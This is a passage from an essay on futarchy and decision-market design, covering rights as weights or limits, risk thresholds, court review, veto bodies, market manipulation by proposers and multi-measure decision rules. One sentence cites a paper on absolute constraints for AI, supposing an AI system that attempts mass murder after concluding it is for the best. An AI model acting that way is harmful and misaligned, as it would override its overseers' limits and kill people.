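When a right is weighted so heavily that almost nothing can outweigh it, even a tiny risk of violating it decides the outcome. At the largest weight, a one-in-200 chance that police will wrongly arrest someone near the building site is enough to stop the school repairs.

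One clear advantage of weights is that they reward prevention. If each wrongful arrest subtracts one point, a training program that prevented 20 wrongful arrests by the existing police would add 20 points, so proposers would look for programs like it. A court that can only reject proposals doesn't give them that incentive.

But a weight on arrests protects people only from arrest, and the ban also harms everyone who stays home because of it. If the proposer raises the fine until nobody dares to protest, the police arrest nobody, and the ban keeps its full 2.5 points. A rule against banning peaceful protest would stop both versions of the ban.

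### Rights as goals and rights as constraints

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick called the view that we should minimize total rights violations a "utilitarianism of rights". Putting violations in the metric is close to this view, except that higher income can also offset them. Nozick thought that rights are side constraints, meaning that we may not violate them even to reduce total violations. According to Essential Scholars (2022), he reasoned that people's capacity to plan and shape their own lives makes it wrong to use them as means to other people's ends.

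In *Consequentializing Constraints*, Portmore says that a moral view contains a constraint against a type of act if it prohibits the act even when doing it would prevent two or more other people from each doing something comparable. Suppose private guards at a port will unlawfully detain five strikers tonight unless the police unlawfully detain one innocent union organizer. If the metric loses a point for every unlawful detention, whoever commits it, detaining the organizer leaves the metric four points higher than not detaining her. A strict limit forbids the police from detaining her, so five people are unlawfully detained instead of one.

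It seems odd to care about a right but not about how often people violate it. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* discusses the reply that wrongs to different people don't add up, because nobody suffers the total. But then harms don't add up either, so five deaths are no worse than one. Another reply is that each person's duty concerns her own conduct. Critics find this self-absorbed, since it lets people avoid doing wrong themselves while the world gets worse.

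A government has a more practical reason for strict limits. The police's detention of the organizer is visible, but nobody can observe the five detentions that didn't happen, and the forecast often comes from someone who wants permission to act. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) makes a related case for absolute constraints on AI systems. A system that attempts mass murder might have correctly concluded that this is for the best, but it is more likely to be badly misaligned. When a market predicts an enormous benefit from violating a right, a designer should similarly suspect the metric or the forecast, especially if the metric's errors are heavy-tailed.

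The economist Amartya Sen took a middle position in 1982, which he called a goal rights system. In this system, respecting rights counts as a goal in judging outcomes, alongside others such as welfare. In his example, a woman can warn a friend about a planned beating only by breaking into another man's room to find out where the friend has gone. Nozick's constraints would forbid the break-in, whereas Sen would weigh the man's privacy against the beating.

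Sen also let the judgment depend on who is acting. Suppose officials treat a violation they commit as six times as bad as one they fail to prevent. They would then refuse to detain the organizer to save five strikers, but would do it to save seven. Portmore also argues that rankings that depend on the agent can accommodate constraints better than Nozick's framework does. A region could build such a ranking into its metric by weighting violations by its own officials more heavily than violations by private guards. This would make it harder, but not impossible, to recruit the police into wrongdoing.

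John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), gave basic liberties priority over income. Once a society is reasonably well off, it may restrict a basic liberty only for the sake of liberty. The protest ban fails this test because it offers only income in return. Rawls would allow a restriction that strengthened the whole system of liberties, but anyone left with less liberty than others would have to find it acceptable, and the jailed organizer would be unlikely to.

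Sen objected that economic needs can be a matter of life and death, and asked why they should always rank below liberty. His objection is weak when a ban makes a comfortable region 2.5% richer, but much stronger when protesters are blocking the only port that can receive food during a famine.

### Limits that yield to disaster

Nozick left open whether side constraints still hold when obeying them would lead to catastrophe. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) objects that his discussion slides from claiming that rights hold "to some extent" to claiming that they hold "entirely." Many people accept that a right can take priority over an ordinary gain in income without accepting that it must take priority over everything.

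On the threshold view, constraints hold until the consequences of obeying them become bad enough. A government may not torture an innocent person to save two lives, but might be allowed to do so to save a thousand. The threshold can be the same for every violation, or it can rise with the seriousness of the wrong.

Suppose the region lets a proposal violate a right if it adds at least 20 points. The protest ban adds far fewer. But a proposal that adds 21 points passes whether it causes one wrongful arrest or a thousand, unless the region has another rule for cases above the threshold. If the region instead requires half a point for every expected arrest, the protest ban must add 20 points, and a proposal expected to cause a thousand arrests must add 500. This sliding threshold is equivalent to giving each expected arrest a weight of 0.5 in the metric. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy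 notes, citing Sen, that sliding thresholds may be equivalent in general to weighing outcomes while giving extra weight to one's own acts.

One problem with a threshold is that people can push a case over it. If a killing is permissible only when it saves at least a thousand people, someone who could save 999 by killing could put one more person in danger so that the killing would save her too. This matters more than the common objection that any particular threshold is arbitrary, such as a thousand lives rather than nine hundred. Laws draw arbitrary lines all the time, as with voting ages, so arbitrariness alone needn't worry a designer much.

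A proposer could reach the threshold more easily by attaching the protest ban to a construction program that would add 18 points by itself, bringing the combined proposal to 20.5. To prevent this, the region should also estimate the program's gain without the ban and apply the threshold only to the 2.5 points the ban adds. Income is also a poor trigger for an exception. The cases that persuade people to abandon strict limits involve many deaths, so the rule should require evidence of deaths on that scale.

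### Limits on risk

So far the number of arrests has been a forecast, and the limit has applied to the ban itself. A limit on arrests has to account for probability, because almost any policy could lead to an arrest. For instance, workers on the rail link might call the police to the site, and the police might arrest the wrong person.

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that absolute prohibitions can't handle such cases. As Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, explains their argument, it considers three possible rules:

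1. Forbid any act that has some chance of being a violation. In the region, this would block the rail link, the school repairs and practically everything else.
2. Forbid only acts that are certain to be violations. This would permit almost everything. If the protest ban caused arrests independently, at an average of 40, the chance of no arrests would be less than one in 100 quadrillion. But it would not be zero, so the ban would pass.
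3. Forbid acts whose chance of being a violation exceeds a threshold, such as 5%. This gives conflicting answers about acts taken one at a time and acts taken together.

Suppose two unrelated policies each have a 3% chance of causing a wrongful arrest. Each chance is below the 5% limit, so the region may adopt either policy. But the chance that at least one of them causes a wrongful arrest is 1 − 0.97² = 5.9%, so the region may not adopt both. With a hundred such policies, the chance would be 95%.

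This violates a principle that Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong." If it is fine to do A whether or not you do B, and fine to do B whether or not you do A, it should be fine to do both. He applies the problem to criminal courts. Suppose a court convicts only when it is 99% sure of guilt. Over 500 convictions, it can expect to punish about five innocent people, and the chance of punishing none is under 1%. A society that refused to accept any risk of punishing the innocent would have to close its courts.

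Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply that rights belong to individuals. If each of two people faces a small enough risk, neither has a complaint, and no one else bears the combined risk. This makes the rule consistent for two policies that affect different people. But if the 40 arrests under the protest ban were spread over 1,000 regular protesters, each would face a 4% risk, and a 5% limit would allow the ban. Lee-Stronach points out that risks can also accumulate for one person. If the region adopted three such bans, each protester's risk of arrest would be about 11.5%.

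Patrick Hawley replied that we should apply the threshold to complete options before choosing among them. The region would rule out any package of policies whose combined risk is too high, then pick the best remaining package. Whether the region may adopt one policy then depends on what else it adopts, just as a family may be able to afford either of two purchases but not both. Huemer's principle therefore no longer applies.

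Lee-Stronach argues against Hawley that every option may be too risky. He imagines a doctor with 30 patients, each 90% likely to need drug A and 10% likely to need drug B. The wrong drug does harm. Drug A has only a 4% chance of suiting all of them, so giving it to everyone will almost certainly harm somebody. Giving everyone drug B is worse, and a mixture means giving some patients a drug that is probably wrong for them. A strict threshold rules out all these options, although giving everyone drug A is plainly the best.

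The region is in the same position, because its present policing already causes some wrongful arrests. If the annual limit is five and existing laws cause eight, the region exceeds the limit even if it adopts nothing. Lee-Stronach therefore distinguishes prohibitions based only on the act from prohibitions based on how the act compares with the alternatives. He proves that no prohibition of the first kind can forbid some uncertain violations, give a verdict in every case, and also always rank one option above another when it is never worse and sometimes better. A rule that compares alternatives can avoid this problem. For the region, that means limiting how many wrongful arrests a policy *adds* to those expected without it.

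A rule that compares alternatives could require the option with the fewest expected violations and use income only to break ties. But then even the tiniest extra risk of a wrongful arrest would outweigh any gain in income. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn discuss a similar problem in *Absolutism and its Limits*, comparing a risk to someone's life with minor ailments. They reject giving lives infinite weight and suggest limiting the total weight of the minor ailments.

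The region could borrow this idea by deducting one point per expected arrest and letting no more than two points of a proposal's income gain count against that deduction. School repairs that gain 0.5 points and carry a 1% chance of one arrest would pass easily, since the deduction is only 0.01 points. A proposal that gains 500 points would fail if it were expected to cause three arrests, because only two of those points would count. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes the difficulty that if some benefit justifies a small risk, a larger benefit seems able to justify a larger one. The two-point cap addresses this by limiting how much benefit can count.

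The cap has to cover related proposals together, or a proposer could split one plan into ten and claim two points for each part. The cap is also harder to defend for income than for headaches, because income pays for ambulances and hospitals. A proposal's large effects on survival should be counted separately.

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, rejects the assumption that we should multiply probabilities by values. In his view, moral rules apply mainly to intentional acts, and a change in risk can change which act a person is performing. He imagines a driver who could take a truck across farmland where children often play out of sight. Crossing is wrong even if the truck carries food to famine victims. During the harvest, when a strictly enforced rule keeps children away, the driver may be required to cross, although some risk remains.

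Policies differ in the same way. A protest ban orders police to arrest people for peacefully assembling, while a school repair program does not, even if it leads to a mistaken arrest. A court can usually see this difference by reading the proposal, without estimating a probability. However, this test misses indirect restrictions, such as a high permit fee.

The court should look at what the policy makes officials do, not what its proposer intended. Huemer considers whether a strict ban on *intentional* harm could avoid the problem of risk, since people usually know their own intentions. He finds that the problem remains when nobody is sure whether the person harmed is innocent. Intentions are even less useful in a decision market, because the proposer can sincerely claim that she only wants to keep freight moving, and the traders who approve her ban may have no opinion about protest.

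For most rights, the best arrangement is therefore to place a strict limit outside the metric on policies that order a violation, and to give violations that happen by mistake a weight in the metric. The metric should cap how far income can offset these mistaken violations.

### Sorting values into weights and limits

A designer can sort each value in five steps.

1. Describe one specific violation to the people who would suffer it, and ask what gain to the region would justify it. If most of them name a gain that an ordinary policy could produce, the value suits a weight. If they refuse every realistic offer, it needs a limit. A survey of all residents isn't enough, because people who never protest may happily sell the rights of those who do.
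2. Write the limit as a sentence that a court could apply to a proposal before adoption. "No policy may forbid peaceful assembly" passes this test, but "no policy may make care less kind" doesn't. If nobody can write such a sentence, use a weight and look for a minimum standard that is easier to recognize.
3. Check whether the same harm also happens by accident, or at the hands of people outside the government. If so, add a weight, since the limit gives nobody a reason to prevent it.
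4. State how the limit treats risk: whose risk counts, over what period, and compared with what. An exception for disasters needs its own evidence and must apply to the violation itself, not to whatever else is in the proposal.
5. Apply the draft rules to past policies. A limit that would have blocked the last ten school repair programs is too broad. A weight that would have approved a policy that people now consider shameful is too low, or should be a limit.

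The table shows how five values might come out.

| Value | Limit | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to assemble | No ban on peaceful protest | Wrongful arrests in ordinary policing |
| Fair trials | No punishment of anyone known to be innocent | Mistaken convictions |
| River | No discharge that makes the water unsafe to drink | Water quality above the safe level |
| Care of frail people | Nobody in public care goes without food, water or medicine | Quality of care above that minimum |
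| Commuting time | None | Minutes spent traveling |

Most important values need both a weight in the metric and a limit outside it, because people treat the worst losses differently from small ones. Residents might accept slightly cloudier water in exchange for a new hospital, but not water that poisons them. Commuting time needs only a weight, since few people think a longer commute violates their rights.

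If the metric gives a right too little weight, proposals will tend to pass with just enough income to offset their violations, and the same neighborhood may suffer most of them. People may also stop using the right while the official count of violations falls, as they would under a protest ban with a ruinous fine. If residents still object after learning exactly what they gained in return, a higher weight is unlikely to satisfy them, and the designer should consider a limit outside the metric.

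A limit may be too strict if the people it protects keep asking for exemptions, or if it blocks new policies over risks smaller than those existing laws pose. Judges who repeatedly invent exceptions are probably applying an unwritten threshold, and the region would do better to write it down. A value can also decline for years without anyone breaking its limit. Nursing homes might give every resident food, water and medicine while cutting the time staff spend talking to them. The homes would still comply with the limit on care, so the metric needs a weight for what the limit leaves out.

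## Courts, veto bodies and proposal reviewers

Futarchy relies mainly on courts to enforce limits on policy. In Hanson's design, courts would check proposals against the bill of rights and the ban on tampering with the metric. They could also reject a definition of welfare that elected representatives had rigged to force a particular policy through.

Representatives who want a certain road could add a term to the metric that is large if the road is built and zero otherwise. Traders would then correctly forecast that building it raises measured welfare. Hanson compares a ban on such terms to the rule that tax laws may not single out one person. He expects to rely on public scandal as well as judges to enforce the ban, and says that if both fail, the country has only gone back to something like ordinary democracy.

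Judges would need to distinguish terms added to rig the metric from terms that reflect genuine values. A penalty for wrongful arrests is allowed, because people think such arrests are bad in themselves. A penalty for loosening discharge permits probably isn't allowed, because its purpose is clean water, which the region could measure directly.

Under Hanson's rules, a policy may name who interprets it, and courts settle only the ambiguities that remain. A proposer could use this gap to let the port's own lawyers decide what counts as a protest. The constitution should therefore reserve any question about rights for the courts.

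### The protest ban in court

The market has approved the protest ban at the port (proposal D), at 102.5 against 100. Someone must now challenge it, which requires *standing*, the legal right to bring a case. Courts usually grant standing to people whom a policy harms personally, so an organizer with a march planned for next month would have no difficulty getting it.

Many constitutional courts would then apply *proportionality review*, which allows a government to limit rights for good enough reasons. In *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, Chilton and Versteeg (2025) write that the court checks whether the government is infringing a right for a legitimate reason and only as far as that reason requires. The test usually has four steps.

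1. **Aim.** The policy must have a legitimate purpose. Keeping freight moving is one.
2. **Suitability.** The policy must serve that purpose. Here the market price helps the government.
3. **Necessity.** No milder policy may do the job as well. Police could keep one lane open for trucks and leave the rest of the road to marchers. Suppose a second market prices that plan at 102. It achieves four-fifths of the gain, so on a strict reading the ban is still "necessary" for the last half point.
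4. **Balance.** The benefit must justify the harm. The ban adds half a point to what the open lane would achieve, and it ends all protest at the port.

A judge would probably strike down the ban at the last step of the proportionality test. But that step weighs income against a right, which a side constraint is supposed to prevent, and a ban worth 30 points might survive it. A designer who wants a strict limit should explicitly forbid outright bans and keep proportionality for partial restrictions, such as permit fees or limits on routes and hours.

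Reviewing proposals before trading avoids the problems that later review creates, though judges will spend time on proposals that the market would have rejected. An approved policy becomes law immediately, so if review comes after adoption, police could clear the port before any judge has read the papers. The prospect of a later ruling also distorts the price. If traders see a 60% chance that a court will annul the ban at once, and their bets stand anyway, the price falls to 0.4 × 102.5 + 0.6 × 100 = 101. A hearing between trading and adoption can bring out new facts that affect the decision, and Hanson concedes that conditional prices mislead in that situation.

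As for the remedy, a court that blocks the ban restores nearly everything. The march goes ahead the following weekend.

### Why the river is harder to defend

Looser discharge permits (proposal B) gradually harm everyone. Suppose the dirtier river costs each of 200,000 residents $50 a year, or $10 million in all, and a lawsuit with expert witnesses costs $500,000. The suit is well worth bringing for the residents as a group, but it makes no sense for one resident to spend $500,000 over a loss of $50 a year. Residents can pool their claims, but someone has to organize them, while the factories already have lawyers.

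Standing to sue is also a problem. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), two members of a conservation group had traveled abroad to see endangered animals and hoped to go back some day. The US Supreme Court held that this hope, without definite plans, did not establish a sufficient injury. A resident who might take her children fishing in ten years is in much the same position.

If she gets a hearing, she must name the right that the permits violate. A limit that only forbids making water unsafe to drink doesn't help her if the discharge kills the fish but leaves the water drinkable. If the constitution protects the river more broadly, she may do well on necessity, since filters might save the factories most of the money with less harm to the fish. The judge must then weigh the damage from the permits against their benefits, but nobody in the region has been measuring the river, and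 a ruling in year six would come too late to save the fish already killed.

Courts can also favor wealthier victims. Chilton and Versteeg's *Courts' Limited Ability to Protect Constitutional Rights* (2018) cites a study of Colombia by David Landau, who found that when judges enforced rights such as healthcare, the money tended to go to better-off people who could afford to sue. A region that relied on lawsuits to protect its rivers might likewise get clean water mainly near expensive houses.

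The region can fix some of this by giving one public body the standing and money to sue on the river's behalf, and by requiring a baseline measurement before any permit changes.

### Evidence on written rights

All this assumes that writing down a right and letting a court rule on it restrains a government. Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg, law professors at the universities of Chicago and Virginia, have assembled much of the evidence on whether it does, and that evidence is discouraging.

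*Using Large-N Data to Examine the Effect of Constitutional Rights* explains the method behind a book published in 2020. The researchers used a record of the rights in the constitutions of 194 countries from 1946 to 2016. For each of eight rights, they first compared countries that had the right with countries that did not. They then compared countries with themselves in the five years before and after they adopted the right. To allow for worldwide trends, they compared these countries with others that left the same right unchanged. Finally, they added statistical controls.

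Countries that adopted constitutional rights to unionize, form political parties and practice religion went on to treat unions, parties and religious groups better. Little changed in countries that adopted rights to free speech, freedom of movement, education and healthcare, or a right not to be tortured. In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), Chilton and Versteeg suggested that a right to unionize creates unions with the means and motive to defend it, while no particular group defends the right not to be tortured.

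In a 2018 essay, Chilton and Versteeg tested whether courts make constitutional rights more effective. They studied nine rights and counted a country as having a constitutional court if its judges are independent and can review laws against the constitution. In the main analysis, none of the nine rights was significantly more effective in countries with such a court, and freedom of movement was significantly less effective. Some alternative calculations favored courts for freedom of religion, freedom from torture and free speech, but the result disappeared in others. Countries with independent courts do respect rights more in general, but Chilton and Versteeg found no sign that these courts increase the effect of writing a right into the constitution.

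These are correlations, and the two authors say their regressions can't establish cause. Countries rewrite their constitutions at unusual moments. Several of the measures also give a whole country a score of 0, 1 or 2 each year, which would miss a court that protected one town's right to march. The results are best read as a warning against assuming that a bill of rights is enough to protect the rights it lists.

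They also suggest keeping the list short. Chilton and Versteeg's 2025 study followed 96 newly adopted constitutions. The quarter with the most rights later had human rights scores about a third of a standard deviation lower than the rest. The cause is again uncertain, but a longer list gives a government more rights to cite as reasons for violating others. Chilton and Versteeg found that Russia's government used the constitution's protection of religion, children and the family to justify restricting free speech. The proposer of the protest ban could similarly say that she is defending dockworkers' right to earn a living. Representatives will find it hard to keep the list short, since most people see no harm in adding to it. More than 4,000 Chileans surveyed before their 2022 referendum held this view, even though most of them planned to vote against the draft constitution.

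### Attacks on the court itself

One explanation for these weak results is that governments retaliate. *Judicial Independence and Court-Curbing* (Versteeg, 2026) describes how Hungary's government changed the membership and jurisdiction of a constitutional court that kept ruling against it, and how Poland's government refused to publish some rulings. Arizona enlarged its supreme court from five judges to seven in 2016, and Georgia went from seven to nine. Legislators could do this because neither state's constitution fixed the number of judges. North Carolina's legislature halved the chief justice's administrative budget in a year of surplus.

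A decision market could weaken courts as easily as it could cap pollution fines. If ordinary law sets a court's budget, traders should bid up a proposal to halve it, because the cut would save money and remove an obstacle to other policies that raise incomes. The constitution should therefore set the number of judges, their terms and a minimum budget, so that the market cannot change them.

A court can be protected without having the last word. Versteeg notes that Canada's parliament can override its supreme court, which people still regard as independent. The region could let elected representatives, but not the market, override a ruling for a fixed period after a public vote. This would protect against judges who read a limit far too broadly. It would do little against a determined majority, and Versteeg doubts that courts can hold out for long once a majority turns on them.

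### Second chambers, ombudsmen and commissioners

Courts wait for somebody to complain. The table compares them with bodies that can act sooner or at less cost to the person harmed.

| Body | What starts its work | Usual power | Where it would help the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | A lawsuit | Annuls the policy | Protest ban |
| Second chamber | Every proposal | Delays or rejects | Disputed trade-offs between values |
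| Ombudsman | A complaint, usually free | Investigates and recommends | Neglect in nursing homes |
| Commissioner for future generations | Its own initiative | Advises, sometimes delays | River |
| Proposal reviewer | Every submission | Refuses to let trading begin | Vague or dishonest terms |

A commissioner for future generations could act to protect the river without an injured plaintiff, but such offices have been fragile. Israel's parliament created one in 2001 and did not appoint a successor when the first commissioner's term ended. Hungary created one in 2008 and merged it into another office within four years. Wales still has a commissioner, who can review public bodies and make recommendations but cannot veto anything. This fits what Chilton and Versteeg found about rights, since unborn people have no organization, such as a union, to defend their interests. Giving an anglers' association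 a seat on the commissioner's board might do more to help the office survive than a grand statement of purpose.

Installing every body in the table would probably make an institution harder to change. The political scientist George Tsebelis calls anyone whose agreement a change requires a *veto player*. In *Veto Players* (2002), he shows that adding one never makes more changes possible and usually makes fewer possible, especially if the newcomer wants something very different from the others.

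If four bodies judge independently, and each approves 80% of good proposals and 50% of harmful ones, all four will approve only 6% of harmful proposals, but also only 41% of good ones. If the four always reach the same verdict, the last three cause delay without adding protection.

Vetoes also protect whatever is already law. If the region had loosened its discharge permits ten years ago, the factories could now use any of the four bodies to block attempts to tighten them. A designer can reduce this danger by letting veto bodies block policies that weaken a protection, but not policies that restore one.

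### The gatekeeper argument

The proposal reviewer in the last row of the table has a different origin. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, posted in August 2026 on a research forum for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that decision markets need someone to screen proposals, even when their metric is just the price of a token, because a proposer could otherwise buy approval.

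Hanson answered this worry by arguing that if traders know someone is bidding to win a decision rather than to make money on the bet, they will trade against him. He cites laboratory experiments in which such manipulators did not make prices less accurate. The post describes cases where too few people trade against the manipulator, with "bag-holder extraction" as its main example.

A proposer asks a DAO to pay $1 million to her own consulting company for work the DAO doesn't need. In the market that assumes rejection, the DAO's token trades at $1.00. Skeptics think it would be worth $0.98 if the payment went through. The DAO approves a proposal when the price assuming approval is at least 2% higher than the price assuming rejection, so the proposer has to keep the approval price at $1.02. She overpays by $0.04 on every token she buys.

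If other traders sell her 10 million tokens, she loses $400,000 on them and collects $1 million. She would break even if they sold her 25 million. If the proposal fails, the exchange cancels her trades and she loses only the cost of submitting it.

The skeptics could stop her by selling more, but unlike voting no, selling means giving up their tokens if the proposal passes. A holder who thinks the token is worth $1.10, and $1.08 after the payment, would lose money by selling at $1.02, so she does nothing even though she opposes the payment.

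The post describes four other attacks. An attacker can promise work but deliver it only if opposition makes manipulation more expensive than the work. An attacker can also submit a plan while a crucial detail is unsettled, so that the price reflects only the favorable case. The other two attacks are keeping a proposal's terms vague so that skeptics are afraid to bet, and threatening to harm the organization if it refuses the proposal.

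One reader replied that holders would react far more strongly than the example assumes. The reader cited the economist David Friedman's argument that once you have paid tribute, there is no natural point at which to refuse the next demand. A DAO that gives in to one such proposal can expect more, so the reader would sell at a discount of 5% to 10% even if the direct loss was only 1% or 2%.

In the example, the size of the discount determines whether the proposer profits. At a 10% discount, the token is worth $0.90 after approval and she overpays by $0.12, so she loses $1.2 million on 10 million tokens, more than she gains. At 5%, she loses $700,000 on the tokens and still makes $300,000 overall.

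The post's author answered that approving one bad proposal doesn't necessarily lead to another, because each one faces the same 2% test. The approval may only show that the DAO was already easy to rob. The reader thought this was itself a reason to sell, and the author partly agreed. But many holders value their tokens so far above the market price that even a 10% loss wouldn't persuade them to sell. I think the author's argument here holds only for markets where holders do most of the selling.

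In Hanson's design, a bank issues the assets in pairs, so anyone can sell without owning any beforehand. According to the post, this helps. The supply of skeptics is still limited, though, because a seller loses heavily if the proposer turns out to know something good about her plan. Factory owners who stood to gain $50 million from looser permits could afford to buy from a great many skeptics.

### Captured and overwhelmed reviewers

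Reviewers bring back the need to trust somebody, which markets were meant to remove. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* concedes that reviewers could let their own harmful proposals through and block everyone else's. MetaDAO already accepts a risk of this kind, since three of its six key-holders can cancel a proposal.

Drawing reviewers by lot makes them harder to bribe. A proposer who needs two votes from a fixed panel of three has to bribe two people. If the region draws each panel from a pool of 30, bribing six of them gives her a friendly majority only about 9% of the time. Reviewers should also have to publish their reasons, be barred from trading in the market, and reject proposals only on listed grounds, with an appeal to the courts. Proposers may word their proposals to avoid the listed grounds, but reviewers who could reject anything they disliked would in effect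 hold the government's power to set policy.

Too many proposals could also overwhelm reviewers. Hanson notes that market prices ignore the cost of evaluating a proposal, because people have already paid it whether or not the proposal passes. He would control the number of proposals by charging a fee, and he imagines traders approving a cut in that fee from $10 million to $10,000. At the lower fee, someone with $10 million could submit 1,000 proposals, which AI would write in an afternoon. An office that can carefully read 200 a year would need five years to review them.

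If unread proposals go to market automatically, a proposer can hide one harmful plan among 999 dull ones. If they wait to be read, anyone can flood the office and delay all the others, including a plan to clean up the river. The region could put each sponsor's proposals in a separate queue, so that a flood delays only the sponsor who sent it, and set the fee high enough to pay for the reading. Residents who can't afford the fee would need another way in, such as a petition with enough signatures to waive it.

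## Decision rules that use several measures

Besides having courts and reviewers read and judge a proposal, a region can forecast a policy's effect on each thing its residents value and use all of those forecasts in the decision. The river, the assembly and care are then no longer unmeasured, provided somebody measures them well. But once a measure affects the decision, proposers have a reason to game it, so the region also needs to keep some measures out of the decision.

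### Two markets for each measure

For each proposal, the region opens the usual pair of conditional markets for every measure. In the river markets, an asset pays a dollar per point of an index that now stands at 100. With income, river, assembly and care, there are eight markets, and their prices give four forecast changes. A rule written in advance turns those four changes into a yes or a no. Four rules are common:

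- **Weighted sum.** Multiply each change by a weight and add the results. The policy passes if the total is above zero.
- **Loss thresholds.** Income must rise, and no other measure may fall by more than a set amount.
- **Lexical order.** Rank the measures. The first one decides, and later ones only break ties.
- **Pareto.** No measure may fall, and at least one must rise.

The table applies the decision rules to the five proposals. The weighted sum gives income a weight of 1 and each of the other measures a weight of 0.1, and the thresholds allow a loss of two points.

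| Proposal | Weighted sum | Loss thresholds | Lexical, income first | Lexical, income last | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Rail link | +2.0, pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| B. Looser discharge permits | +1.0, pass | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| C. Closing low-rent housing | +3.5, pass | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| D. Protest ban at the port | −0.5, fail | fail | pass | fail | fail |
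| E. School repairs | +0.7, pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Putting income first in the lexical order does not change any decisions, because all five proposals raise income and so leave no ties for the other measures to break. Putting it last, after assembly, river and care, leads to the same decisions as the Pareto rule. The rail link leaves the first three measures tied, so the decision depends on income. The school repairs pass because they improve care, so income is not considered.

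A weighted sum doesn't need separate markets. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so a single market in the combined index would lead to the same decision. Separate markets show residents what they are giving up, but they also spread traders across more markets. Ten measures require 20 markets for every proposal, and some of them will attract few bets.

The other rules need the separate prices, which can hide risk because each one is an average. A plan with a 10% chance of lowering the river index by 15 points has an average loss of 1.5 points, so it passes a two-point threshold. To limit the chance of a bad outcome, the region would need another market, in an asset that pays a dollar if the river index ends below 98.

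### What a weighted sum lets through

With a weight of 0.1 on assembly, a plan that adds 10 points to income can lower assembly by 99 points and still pass.

The housing closure (C) scores best because its five-point loss in care counts for only half a point. The region would have to give care a weight above 0.8 to stop the closure, and even that would not address the metric gaming that produced the four-point gain.

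Fixed weights also penalize a fall in the river index from 100 to 80 as much as a fall from 20 to 0. The region can correct this by using the logarithm of the index, so that each halving lowers the score by the same amount and each lost point reduces it more as the river gets worse.

### False blocks and slow losses

Loss thresholds stop income from paying for large losses, but every threshold is another chance to block a harmless policy by mistake. Suppose a policy has no effect on ten protected measures, and each market has an independent 5% chance of wrongly showing too large a loss. The chance of at least one false block is

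1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

If the errors tend to occur together, the figure is lower, but it can't fall below 5%.

The region can reduce false blocks by allowing larger losses. If pricing errors follow a bell curve, a 5% chance of wrongly showing a two-point loss implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The region would have to raise each threshold to about 3.1 points to bring the chance of any false block among the ten measures down to 5%. But it would then catch fewer harmful policies. The chance of blocking a policy that would really lower the river measure by three points would fall from 79% to 46%.

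A weighted sum is less affected by this kind of error, because errors in different markets partly cancel. Ten independent errors of that size, each weighted 0.1, give the sum a standard deviation of only 0.38 points.

Thresholds also fail to prevent small losses from accumulating. If 50 policies each reduce the river's quality by 0.2%, each passes easily, but together they reduce it by about 9.5% (1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.095).

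The region therefore needs a cumulative baseline, which compares the river with its condition in a fixed year and gives all policies a shared budget for losses. With a two-point budget, ten policies that each lose 0.2 points would pass and the eleventh would fail. The region can't track these losses from prices alone, because each is smaller than a bid-ask spread of 0.3 points. It has to measure the river regularly and correct the running total.

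A drought could use up the budget without any policy being at fault. The rule should then block only policies that would lower the river further. Otherwise, it would reject the school repairs because of the weather. A shared budget also rewards whoever submits first. A trivial plan in January can use up the budget that a hospital needs in June, so the region might make proposers bid for it.

### Ties and the status quo

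Lexical order suits a value that people refuse to trade for money, but it works badly with continuous measures because exact ties are rare. Suppose forecast changes in the first measure follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of two points, and the region rounds prices to the nearest tenth of a point. The first measure would tie for about one proposal in 50. If the second behaves the same way, the third would matter for about one in 2,500, and later measures would almost never matter.

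Treating small differences as ties can also let a series of approved plans lead back to the starting point. Suppose the river score takes priority over income, differences of less than one point count as ties, and both measures start at 100. One plan takes the river to 99.2 and income to 101. The river scores tie, so the plan passes on income. A second plan takes the river to 98.4 and income to 102, and it passes for the same reason. A third plan returns both to 100. It passes despite lowering income because it raises the river score by 1.6 points, which is too much for a tie. The region is back where it began, but under Hanson's sample settings it has paid three proposers $1 million each. Comparing every plan with a fixed baseline, as with the loss budget, would prevent this loop.

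The Pareto rule is also sensitive to forecast error. If a policy has no effect on the river, assembly or care, each forecast change is about as likely to come out slightly negative as slightly positive, so the chance that none of the three is negative is one in eight. With ten such measures, it is about one in a thousand. Tolerating small forecast losses to allow for this error turns the rule into a set of loss thresholds.

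Even with perfect forecasts, the Pareto rule protects existing policies. It blocks a new protest ban at the port. But if an earlier government had already imposed the ban, the rule would also block its repeal, because repeal would raise assembly by 30 points but lower income by 2.5 points. The threshold rule would also keep the ban, because it requires income to rise. The repeal would pass under the weighted sum, with a score of +0.5. The exemption for veto bodies, which lets through policies that restore a protection, could be applied here too to allow the repeal.

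Economists usually apply the Pareto test to people, and applying it to measures instead gives weaker protection. If a reform improves care for half of nursing home residents and worsens it equally for the other half, average care doesn't change, so the reform passes on every measure even though half the residents are worse off.

### Why honest forecasts can require random decisions

All four rules depend on accurate prices, but cancelling bets can reward traders for misleading forecasts, as Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, describe a manager who will hire whichever of two developers has the higher market price for finishing on time. The prices imply a 60% chance for developer A and 80% for developer B. A trader believes the true figures are 70% and 80%. If she only raises A's price to 70%, the manager still hires B,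 bets on A are cancelled, and she earns nothing. If she also pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A and she profits from having corrected A's price.

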